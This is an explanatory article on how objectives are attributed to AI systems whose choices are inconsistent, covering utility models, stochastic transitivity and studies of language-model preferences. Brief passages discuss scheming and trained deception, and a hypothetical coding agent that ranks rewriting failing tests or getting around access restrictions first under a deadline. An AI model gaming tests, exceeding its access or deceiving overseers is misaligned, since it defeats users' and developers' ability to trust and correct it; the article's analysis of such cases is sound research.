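# Attributing an objective to an inconsistent AI system

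## What inconsistent choice is and why an objective is still attributed

An objective, or goal, is what a system is trying to bring about, according to whoever describes it. People routinely attribute objectives to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They say that a chess program wants to win, or that a programming assistant cares more about passing tests than about writing correct code. Each attribution relies on a rule, often unspoken, for inferring the objective from the evidence.

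The evidence for an AI system's objective usually consists of its choices, which are often inconsistent. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. It may also reverse a choice when the same two options are presented in the opposite order. The standard theory of choice represents an objective by a utility function, and only consistent choosers have one. On a strict reading of that theory, such a system has no objective, although researchers, developers and users still attribute objectives to it.

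### Preference orderings and utility functions

A preference is a comparison of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classes preferences as subjective evaluations because they belong to someone, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. Theorists disagree about how preferences relate to choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On that view, a machine's preferences are harder to study, because the observer sees only its choices and has to infer what explains them.

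A preference ordering ranks a set of options from best to worst, possibly with ties. One of the two conditions it must meet is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the chooser prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent between them. A chooser violates completeness by having no answer at all, not even that the options are equally good, as when a person cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing comparisons preferential gaps. The paper's forced-choice method tends to hide these gaps because the prompt describes two states of the world and tells the model to reply with only "A" or "B", so the model returns a letter even if it has no view on how they compare.

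Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) sets out that when a chooser's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, there is a utility function U that assigns each option a number, with U(A) > U(B) exactly when the chooser prefers A to B. For example, if a traveller prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the plane, U could assign 3 to the train, 2 to the bus and 1 to the plane. The numbers 90, 7 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters. Measuring how strongly the traveller prefers the train would require richer evidence, typically choices between lotteries.

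No assignment of numbers to options can represent cyclic preferences. If a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the numbers would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

The money pump is philosophers' practical argument that cycles are also a defect. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange she prefers. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She is now 30 cents poorer and holds the stamp she came in with, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Critics can dispute the argument's assumption that each swap remains worth some money to her however much she has already paid.

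Preferences can form a cycle even when the agent has a clear reason for each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the other balls equally attractive.

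### Four kinds of inconsistency

The mildest inconsistency in an AI system is giving different answers to the same prompt. A language model produces text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.70 and "B" a probability of 0.30, and the software draws at random from those probabilities, the model will answer "A" in about seven runs out of ten. A user who asks once and gets "B" has seen a real but unrepresentative output. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

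Cycles among options are more serious, because they can persist even when an observer looks only at the majority answer for each pair. Chawla and colleagues gave language models pairs of people from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one party or another. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

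Other reversals come from the order of the options or the wording of the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models made the same choice between a short-term and a long-term option when the two options swapped places and when their labels changed from a and b to x and y. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) offered 20 models pairs of gambles and found somewhat more transitive choices when the prompt gave the chance of winning as a percentage (29.16%) than when it gave the equivalent fraction (7/24).

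Researchers commonly deal with order effects by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results, as Mazeika and colleagues do. Averaging removes the bias from the estimate but discards information. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% on every pair, the same as a model that picks at random, even though its choices are entirely predictable.

Finally, choices can change with persona or situation. A persona is a character that a language model adopts, with traits and preferences that shape its output. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the model gpt-oss-120B on a classic framing experiment, which offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble and describes the stakes as either gains or losses. With no persona and no label in the prompt identifying the experiment, the model took the sure option almost every time under both descriptions. When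 it played a disagreeable character, it took the sure option only about half the time. With the label present, the same character preferred the gamble when the stakes were described as gains, a reversal of the usual effect. The experiment used a single pair of scenarios in each subject area, so it illustrates the phenomenon but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Telling a change of wording from a change of situation is partly a matter of judgement. Writing 7/24 as a percentage gives a chooser no reason to switch. An approaching deadline might, so a system that switches when the deadline appears may be responding sensibly to a different problem. Other cases fall in between. When Song and colleagues showed twelve of their models a record of the ten choices each had just made, all twelve became less consistent on their weakest test of transitivity. Whether that record is part of the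 problem or a distraction depends on what the observer counts as the same choice, which the observer has to decide before calling any two answers inconsistent.

### Choice probability and strong stochastic transitivity

A strict definition of preference fits a chooser that always gives the same answer. When a system's answers vary, researchers instead use the choice probability P(A, B), the share of repeated trials in which the system picks A over B. With language models, they can sometimes read this number from the model's computed probabilities instead of counting answers. *CurmElo*, a paper on producing rankings from forced choices, gives a convention dating back to Block and Marschak, under which a chooser prefers A to B, or is indifferent, when P(A, B) is at least one half.

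Transitivity then comes in several strengths. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, which concerns odour choices in a roundworm, sets them side by side. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two earlier rates, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger:

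P(A, C) ≥ max[P(A, B), P(B, C)].

If A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 80%, the strong condition holds only if A beats C in at least 80%. A rate of 60% would violate it without creating a cycle, since A would still beat C in most trials. A rate of 40% would violate the weak condition too, and the majority choices would form a cycle.

Strong stochastic transitivity matters because it follows from a simple model of inconsistent choice. In this model, each option has a fixed utility. On every trial, the system adds independent random noise to each utility, drawn from the same distribution for every option, and picks the option with the higher total. P(A, B) then depends only on the gap between the utilities of A and B. It equals one half when the gap is zero and grows as the gap widens. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, neither gap is negative. The gap between A and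 C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Large and repeated violations of this condition count against the model in a way that a few surprising answers do not. The reasoning makes no assumptions about what goes on inside the chooser, so it applies to both roundworms and language models.

### What an attribution is for

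One reason to attribute an objective to a system is to predict what it will do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, where knowing any two is often enough to make a reasonable guess at the third. Users constantly rely on this. For example, a programmer who notices that a model "thinks" the project uses one package manager when it uses another will correct the prompt and expect better results. That expectation makes sense only if the programmer also assumes the model is trying to complete the task.

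Attributing an objective to a system also has implications for cases that nobody has observed, where other explanations may imply different behavior. Smith and colleagues consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers so far are consistent with both a desire to mislead Alice and a learned response triggered by her name. If the model wants to mislead her, it should change tactics when she becomes suspicious, whereas a learned response should continue regardless.

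It is harder to make such predictions about language models than about animals. With an animal, an observer can usually assume a few basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and that both shift easily with context. Song and colleagues conclude from their results that the models lack a stable utility representation, but a system without a utility function can still behave in regular ways. Most of the cycles in their data, for example, ran in a direction already seen in experiments with people.

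The other purpose is to support alignment claims, which are statements about whether a system's objectives are dangerous or unintended. People use these claims to argue about whether a system is safe to deploy, and developers' safety arguments often rest on them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that risk depends on a system's inclinations as well as its capabilities, so a highly capable AI that does not "want" to harm people is less worrying than an equally capable one that does. Concern about scheming, in which a system deceives its developers to get around their safety checks, also depends on attributed goals. To describe a system as scheming is to say that it knows it is in training, wants some outcome and acts accordingly.

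Researchers could stop describing models in terms of goals and measure only their behaviour, for example by testing whether a model acts differently when a prompt makes it obvious that it is being evaluated. Smith and colleagues consider this a promising practical approach. But it does not distinguish a system that deceives to achieve something from one that produces false statements for a more mundane reason, and what the system might do when circumstances change depends on which kind it is.

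Four accounts try to say what an attribution to an inconsistent system could mean:

- On the account of one utility function plus noise, the system has a single consistent ranking of outcomes, and a random element explains the choices that depart from it.
- On the account of a coalition, the system contains several subagents, each with consistent preferences of its own, or several shards, learned influences that are active in situations like those in which training reinforced them, and its inconsistencies come from how these parts combine.
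- On the account of context-indexed objectives, the system has an objective only relative to a stated kind of situation, instruction or persona.
- On the account of the intentional stance, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has an objective to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour.

### A coding agent with three responses

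A hypothetical case allows a comparison of the accounts on the same data. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, meets an obstacle, such as a test that keeps failing or a task that needs access the agent does not have. It has three possible responses, labelled finish, ask and report. It can finish the task by any available route, which might include rewriting the test or getting around the access restriction. It can also ask the user what to do, or report failure and stop.

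The agent's ranking of its three responses depends on the context. Under a deadline it ranks finish first, ask second and report last. On an unfamiliar system the order is ask, report, finish, and during an audit it is report, finish, ask. An evaluator offers the agent each pair of responses 100 times in each context, for 900 trials in all. In this example the agent follows the ranking for its context on every trial, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

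| Result | Deadline | Unfamiliar system | Audit | All contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish chosen over ask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Ask chosen over report | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 of 300 |
| Report chosen over finish | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 of 300 |

Within any one context, the system's choices are complete and transitive. An evaluator who pools the trials without recording the context finds a cycle in which the system chooses finish over ask, ask over report, and report over finish, each with probability two thirds.

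## One utility function plus noise

An evaluator who finds the cycle in the coding agent's pooled choices can still hold that the agent has one ranking of its three responses and often fails to act on it. The evaluator then models those failures as noise, a random term added to the utilities.

### The case for a single objective

People already reason this way about one another. A chess player who carelessly loses a rook still wants to win, and her opponent will predict her next move better by assuming this than by assuming she also wanted to lose the rook. If the opponent couldn't allow for mistakes, he would have to conclude that she has no objective, or invent one that losing the rook served.

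A single objective also makes the system's choices simpler to describe. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and an observer with no theory would need a separate number for each pair. A utility function with noise needs at most two numbers per outcome, its average utility and its variability, or 1,000 in all. Those numbers give a prediction for every pair, including pairs the system has never been asked about. If the predictions are right, the system's choices are consistent in a way that random answers would not be.

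The account also implies that mistakes should cluster where two options have nearly equal utility. A system fits the account well if it always prefers saving a child to receiving a coffee mug but wavers between a car and a few thousand dollars. A system that wavers over the child and never over the car fits badly, whatever utilities the observer assigns to the other outcomes. The account can therefore turn out to be wrong, so it does more than explain away inconsistent choices.

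### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people who compare two things perceive each of them with some random error. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the utility of an outcome x on a given trial is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The system picks the outcome with the higher draw. Since the difference between two independent normal draws is also normal,

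P(x, y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that μ(x) exceeds μ(y) by 1. If both variances are 0.5, the system picks x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both are 2, the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%. More noise pushes the choice probability towards 50% but never past it, so x stays the majority choice.

Letting each outcome have its own variance makes the model more permissive than one with equal noise for every option. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. A then beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time. The model still guarantees moderate stochastic transitivity and rules out cycles among majority choices,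 because the majority always favors the outcome with the higher mean.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians, published a closely related model in 1952. It uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(A, B) = exp[βu(A)] / (exp[βu(A)] + exp[βu(B)]) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(u(A) − u(B))]).

The parameter β controls the noise. At β = 0, the system picks at random regardless of the utilities. If A is better than B by one unit, the system picks A 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the system's choices become perfectly consistent.

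The formula makes sharper predictions than transitivity alone. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 80%, the odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, or 90%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that the figure be at least 80%. The Thurstone model with equal variances predicts 91% from the same data, and in practice the two models are hard to tell apart.

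Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, commonly use the same expression. They assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes each action a with probability proportional to exp[βQ(a)], where Q(a) is the expected total reward after taking a. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model with Q in place of u. The name comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability of a physical state from its energy and temperature. β corresponds to one divided by the temperature, so the agent chooses almost at random when β is near zero and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

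An agent's choices identify only the product βu. An agent with utilities of 0 and 2 and β = 1 behaves the same as one with utilities of 0 and 1 and β = 2, so the data cannot show whether an agent cares more about the outcome or makes fewer errors. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, such as setting β to 1. This is a mild case of the general difficulty of separating what an agent wants from how it errs.

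The temperature setting of a language model uses the same formula. A model that answers "A" with probability 70% at temperature 1 has odds of 7 to 3. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the probability to 84%. But a fitted noise term covers everything the utilities don't explain, including the effects of wording and order, so it can remain large even if the software always picks the model's most probable answer.

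### Fitting the model to choices

To fit a utility function, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked a model to compare pairs of them. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1. Asking about every pair would have been expensive, so their program selected 8,965, about 7% of the total. It began with random pairs and fitted provisional utilities. It then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar provisional utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, since those answers would be the most informative.

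The next step is to average over presentation order. If a model picks x in nine of ten runs when x comes first and in five of ten when it comes second, x receives 14 of 20 votes, a choice probability of 70%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the elicitation with 136 to 168 outcomes in each subject area, gives each option half a vote when a reply is neither "A" nor "B".

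A computer then searches for the utilities that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. If n(A, B) is the number of times the system picked A over B, the quantity to maximise is

log L = Σ { n(A, B) log P(A, B) + n(B, A) log P(B, A) },

with the sum running over all the pairs. Changing the sign and dividing by the number of choices gives the average loss per choice. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A prediction that gave the actual choice a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats whichever way the choice goes. A confident mistake costs far more: if the system does something to which the model gave a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.303.

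A flexible model can fit its own data well and still predict badly, so the last step is to test it on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fit. Mazeika and colleagues draw these pairs at random and check whether the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one the system usually picks. They call the share of correct predictions utility model accuracy. Every pair counts equally in this share, whether the system splits it 55 to 45 or 100 to 0.

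### Mazeika and colleagues on emergent value systems

Mazeika and colleagues released *Utility Engineering* in February 2025 and presented a fuller version at the NeurIPS conference later that year. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranging from under a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured scale by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They also ran the same procedure on a simulated chooser that answered "A" or "B" at random.

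| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Correlation with MMLU score across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.87 |
| Utility model accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.76 |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% | −0.79 (for the logarithm of the rate) |

Average confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly ten and ten. The cycle percentages are converted from the logarithms that Mazeika and colleagues report. They write that the rate falls below 1% in the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o converts to about 2.5%. Both rates are far below the rate for random answers.

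The gap between 92.0% and 50.3% is strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow some common order, but weaker evidence about the fine detail of that order. Many randomly drawn pairs contain a catastrophe and a minor gift, and a rough sorting of outcomes into terrible, neutral and good would get most of those right. Finding out whether the remaining errors are independent noise requires a separate test, because accuracy measures only how many errors there are.

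Further experiments tested whether the utilities behave as decision theory predicts, including one on lotteries. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The average discrepancy from this rule was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The same trend held, with a weaker correlation, when the prompt named an uncertain event such as an election and left the model to work out the probabilities.

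Another experiment replaced the forced choice with an open question, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The researchers separately fitted utilities to the possible answers and counted how often the model's free answer had the highest utility. The rate exceeded 60% in the largest models. This is evidence that the ranking is not an artefact of the two-letter format, although both formats involve imaginary situations.

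Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the numbers a network computes while processing the outcome's description. In the smallest model, the probes predicted preferences little better than chance, but in larger models they were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fit. A successful probe shows that the network's internal state contains information about the ranking. To show that the network uses this information when it chooses, a researcher would have to alter the information and observe the choice change.

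The most widely discussed results are exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. They then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences when a user asks about them directly.

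Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense" and that AI outputs are shaped by utility maximisation. The coherence results support the first claim if a value system means a stable ranking of described outcomes. The second claim needs more evidence, because a model that had merely learned which outcomes people tend to call good would also give coherent answers, and would do so more reliably the better it had learned this. The same explanation fits their finding that the utilities of different models grow more alike with scale, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Mazeika and colleagues reply that utilities have more structure than ordinary biases and can guide action, but whether utilities do guide action outside questionnaires is an empirical question.

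They also showed that developers can change the utilities. They used another language model to simulate a citizens' assembly and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match its votes. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. The share of open questions on which it gave its highest-utility answer fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. So for a model of this size, the fitted objective poorly predicted its answers to open questions both before and after the training.

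### Objections to the elicitation, and replies

Mazeika and colleagues reply to critics who point to order effects that a model expresses indifference by always picking the same letter when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities better at predicting choices on held-out pairs across many models.

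In the example, the option's letter determined the answer only when the two prizes were close in value. This is persuasive evidence about when position matters, but it doesn't show that the system was indifferent between those prizes. A small bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide near-ties without changing clear preferences. A researcher could keep the order of the options in the data and add a bonus δ to the utility of the first one. The utility model would then predict the "A" answers instead of recording them as an even split.

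A more serious difficulty is that the prompt, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", doesn't specify that choosing one outcome prevents the other. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. Because people survive serious illnesses every day, hearing that one more person has survived may add little to what the model already assumes, whereas an unexpected gift of money is plainly good news. On this reading, choosing the money doesn't show that the model is willing to let anyone die. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem among their limitations, noting that each model supplies its own background assumptions and that one that believed cancer was already cured might place little value on hearing so. They report little distortion in practice. Even so, the answers don't justify the phrase "willing to trade" unless the prompt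 makes the sacrifice explicit.

Their robustness checks cover seven languages, changes of punctuation and spelling, different phrasings, different option labels, and long software-engineering logs placed before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that none of these changes alters the task the model is performing when it chooses. They embedded the questions in tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and let the models reason briefly before answering.

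Their study also extends the method to newer systems, fitting Thurstone utilities over 50 outcomes for five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. The broad order of the categories held when the task changed, but rankings within a category varied substantially, and the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. Exchange rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on the fitted parameters. If two goods share the same slope a, the ratio of quantities with equal utility is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. With a = 0.3, a shift of 0.27 in Δb multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5, yet would barely disturb the overall ranking on a utility scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. An evaluator can therefore trust a fitted utility function to place an asteroid strike below a kayak, but not to estimate how many lives in one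 country the model equates with one in another.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is mainly about a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour, but it also offers some reassurance about the fitting itself. For each religion, animal species or country, it compares the number of individuals saved with the fitted utility, which should always rise with that number. The average rank correlation was 0.9998, so the procedure can evidently recover an obvious order. However, this check only covers quantities of the same good, and the disputed exchange rates depend on comparisons between different goods.

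### Measuring inconsistency without a noise model

Economists also handle inconsistent choices without assuming how errors are distributed. They ask how far the choices would have to change for some utility function to fit them exactly.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent has $10 a day to spend on computing and storage. On Monday computing costs $1 an hour and storage costs $2 a unit, and the agent spends its $10 on two hours and four units. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it spends its $10 on four hours and two units. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the agent could have bought it with $2 to spare. No utility function that rises with more of either good can fit both purchases.

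The economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. The analyst relaxes the test by counting a purchase as evidence of preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost less than some fraction e of the money spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, and a fully consistent record scores 1. Here the rejected basket cost exactly 80% of the budget each time, so the index is 0.8. A common reading is that the agent behaved like a consistent shopper who wastes up to 20% of their money.

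The Houtman-Maks index instead measures how much of the record a single utility function can fit, by finding the largest set of choices that contains no contradiction. In the example, that is one purchase out of two. If the agent made eight more purchases that created no new contradictions, the index would rise to nine out of ten. Afriat's index would stay at 0.8 because the original contradiction would be just as costly.

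These indices do not require assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but they give no probability for the next choice. A high score is also informative only when compared with what random choices would score on the same budgets. When budgets rarely overlap, even a random shopper has few chances to contradict itself and may score close to 1.

### Fitting the coding agent

One utility function plus noise cannot reproduce the cycle in the coding agent's 900 trials. Each response appears in 600 trials, and the agent picks it in 300 of them. Finish, for example, wins 200 trials against ask and 100 against report. The Bradley-Terry fit depends only on these totals, because the best-fitting utilities make each option's predicted number of wins equal the observed number. Since all three options have the same total and face each other equally often, their fitted utilities are equal. The model therefore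 predicts 50% for every pair, whereas the evaluator observed one option winning 67% of the time in each. Its loss is 0.693 nats per choice, the same as random guessing.

A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each response does slightly better, lowering the loss to about 0.674. It can reproduce the 67% for one pair by giving the third response a very large variance, but the other two pairs then stay at 50%. The fit is equally good whichever response takes the large variance, so the data don't favor any of the three versions.

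The Houtman-Maks index gives a similar result. The best strict ranking agrees with 500 of the 900 choices, or 56%. Three rankings tie for this score. They are the ones the agent follows under a deadline, on an unfamiliar system and during an audit, but the evaluator could not tell this from the index.

Equal utilities would mean that the agent does not care how it responds to an obstacle. That is false in every context, since the agent never departs from its ranking. Predicting the observed two-thirds rate for each pair would reduce the loss to 0.637 nats, and knowing the context would reduce it to zero. Most of what the fit treats as noise is therefore information that the evaluator discarded when pooling the trials. The failure is evidence against a single ranking of the three responses with independent errors, but not against the agent having an objective within a single context. The example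 was constructed to contain a cycle, so it cannot show how often real agents behave this way.

A defender of the single utility function can reply that the evaluator described the options too coarsely. Finishing under a deadline and finishing during an audit are different outcomes, and an agent may reasonably value them differently. With nine options instead of three, one utility function fits all 900 trials. But this function predicts nothing about a fourth context. The trials also don't show how the agent would rank finishing under a deadline against asking during an audit, since none of them offers that choice.

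## A coalition of subagents or shards

On the coalition account, the coding agent has several rankings of the same three options (finish, ask and report). Each ranking is consistent, but combining them produces the cycle in the agent's choices.

### Consistent rankings that combine into a cycle

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are transitive. Suppose three colleagues vote on how to handle a failing test. From best to worst, Ana ranks the responses finish, ask, report. Ben ranks them ask, report, finish, and Carla ranks them report, finish, ask. Ana and Carla outvote Ben to choose finish over ask, Ana and Ben outvote Carla to choose ask over report, and Ben and Carla outvote Ana to choose report over finish, which completes the cycle.

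The coding agent follows these rankings in its three contexts. Pooling the trials is equivalent to an election in which each context contributes 100 votes on every pair.

The same thing can happen within one person. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that we should expect people who judge options by many criteria to have circular preferences. For example, a tenant might compare three flats by rent, size and location. Flat 1 is best on rent, second on location and worst on size. Flat 2 is best on size, second on rent and worst on location. Flat 3 is best on location, second on size and worst on rent. If she always picks the flat that wins on two of the three criteria, she will choose flat 1 over flat 2, flat 2 over flat 3 and flat 3 over flat 1. May thought such cases were so common that utility theory could not even approximately describe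 people's preferences in many economic situations.

Another reason to take the idea seriously for AI systems is that developers often train one model on many tasks with different rewards. A coding agent that earned reward for passing tests on some tasks and for asking permission on others could have learned two separate tendencies, and training may never have forced it to reconcile them.

### How the combining rule shapes the inconsistency

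Describing a system as a coalition predicts very little without a rule for how its members reach a decision. The table applies four such rules to the coding agent's three rankings, treating each ranking as a subagent that is present on every trial.

| Rule | Behaviour of the whole | Result for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the members' utilities with fixed weights | One utility function, with no cycles | Finish, ask, report on every trial (with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) |
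| Take a majority vote on each pair | Possibly a fixed cycle | Finish over ask, ask over report, report over finish, each 100% of the time |
| Let any member veto a change | Incomplete preferences and attachment to the status quo | Whichever response is already the default |
| Let one member, drawn at random, decide | A mixture of orderings | The same cycle as under majority voting, but with each choice made 67% of the time |

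For the weighted sum, suppose that each member assigns 2 to its favourite response, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. The deadline ranking has a weight of 0.5, the unfamiliar-system ranking 0.3 and the audit ranking 0.2. Finish then scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, ask scores 1.1 and report scores 0.7. Whatever the weights, each response receives a single number, so the coalition has an ordinary utility function, and an observer who saw only its choices could not distinguish it from a single agent.

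An evaluator can test for the other rules. Asking the same question many times distinguishes majority voting, which always gives the same answer, from random selection, which doesn't. If vetoes govern the system, changing only the default response should change its behaviour.

### The limit on mixtures of orderings

If one ranking, drawn at random, decides each choice, there is a limit to how strong a cycle can be. Take any strict ranking of A, B and C and count how many of these statements are true of it: A is above B, B is above C, C is above A. They cannot all be true, because that would be a cycle. They cannot all be false either, because that would be a cycle in the opposite direction. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true. The three choice probabilities add up to the average count across the rankings in the mixture, and an average of ones and twos must lie between 1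 and 2:

1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle condition. It holds however many rankings are in the mixture and whatever their weights.

The coding agent's three rates of two thirds add up to exactly 2, the highest total a mixture of strict orderings can reach. If the agent had made each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, and no such mixture could explain it. With 300 trials for each pair, random variation typically moves the total by about 0.05, so 2.4 would be decisive, but 2.05 could easily be due to chance. A total of 2.4 would still rule out only a coalition that selects a member at random to make each choice, because a coalition that votes by majority can reach 3.

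Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the condition with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 offers, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. The student wonders whether she is rational, but she always chooses the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Another student's adviser picks the centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking. But he picks the coffee shop over the centre 30% of the time, so the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2, and no mixture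 of rankings can produce his choices.

The example matters because psychologists had long treated cycles in majority choices as evidence of intransitive preferences. In 1969 Amos Tversky asked eight students to choose between five gambles, two at a time, and showed each student all ten pairs 20 times. He concluded that individuals could be intransitive, and hundreds of later papers cited him. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one of the violations of transitivity statistically significant. *Risky decision making*, a later study of transitivity, notes that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment did not reproduce the pattern.

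Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle condition on 107 data sets, each combining the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. This is good evidence that pooled data can show a cycle even when nobody has cyclic preferences. It is weaker evidence on whether one person holds several rankings, because the rankings in these data could belong to different people. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which the same person answered repeatedly, including Tversky's, and concluded that the results of many studies designed to provoke intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences.

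With three options, passing the test is only modest evidence for a mixture, because three random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a total within the limits two times in three. With five options, 20 such inequalities must all hold, which is much less likely to happen by chance. With six or more, a mixture must also meet conditions that the triangle inequalities don't capture.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) highlights the assumption that the chooser draws a new ranking for each choice. Suppose an evaluator asks the coding agent about all three pairs in one session. The agent's answers will form a cycle in a third of sessions if it draws a new ranking for each question, but never if it uses one ranking for the whole session. Both cases give the same pooled rates of two thirds, so the evaluator needs to record which answers came from the same session to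 tell the two cases apart.

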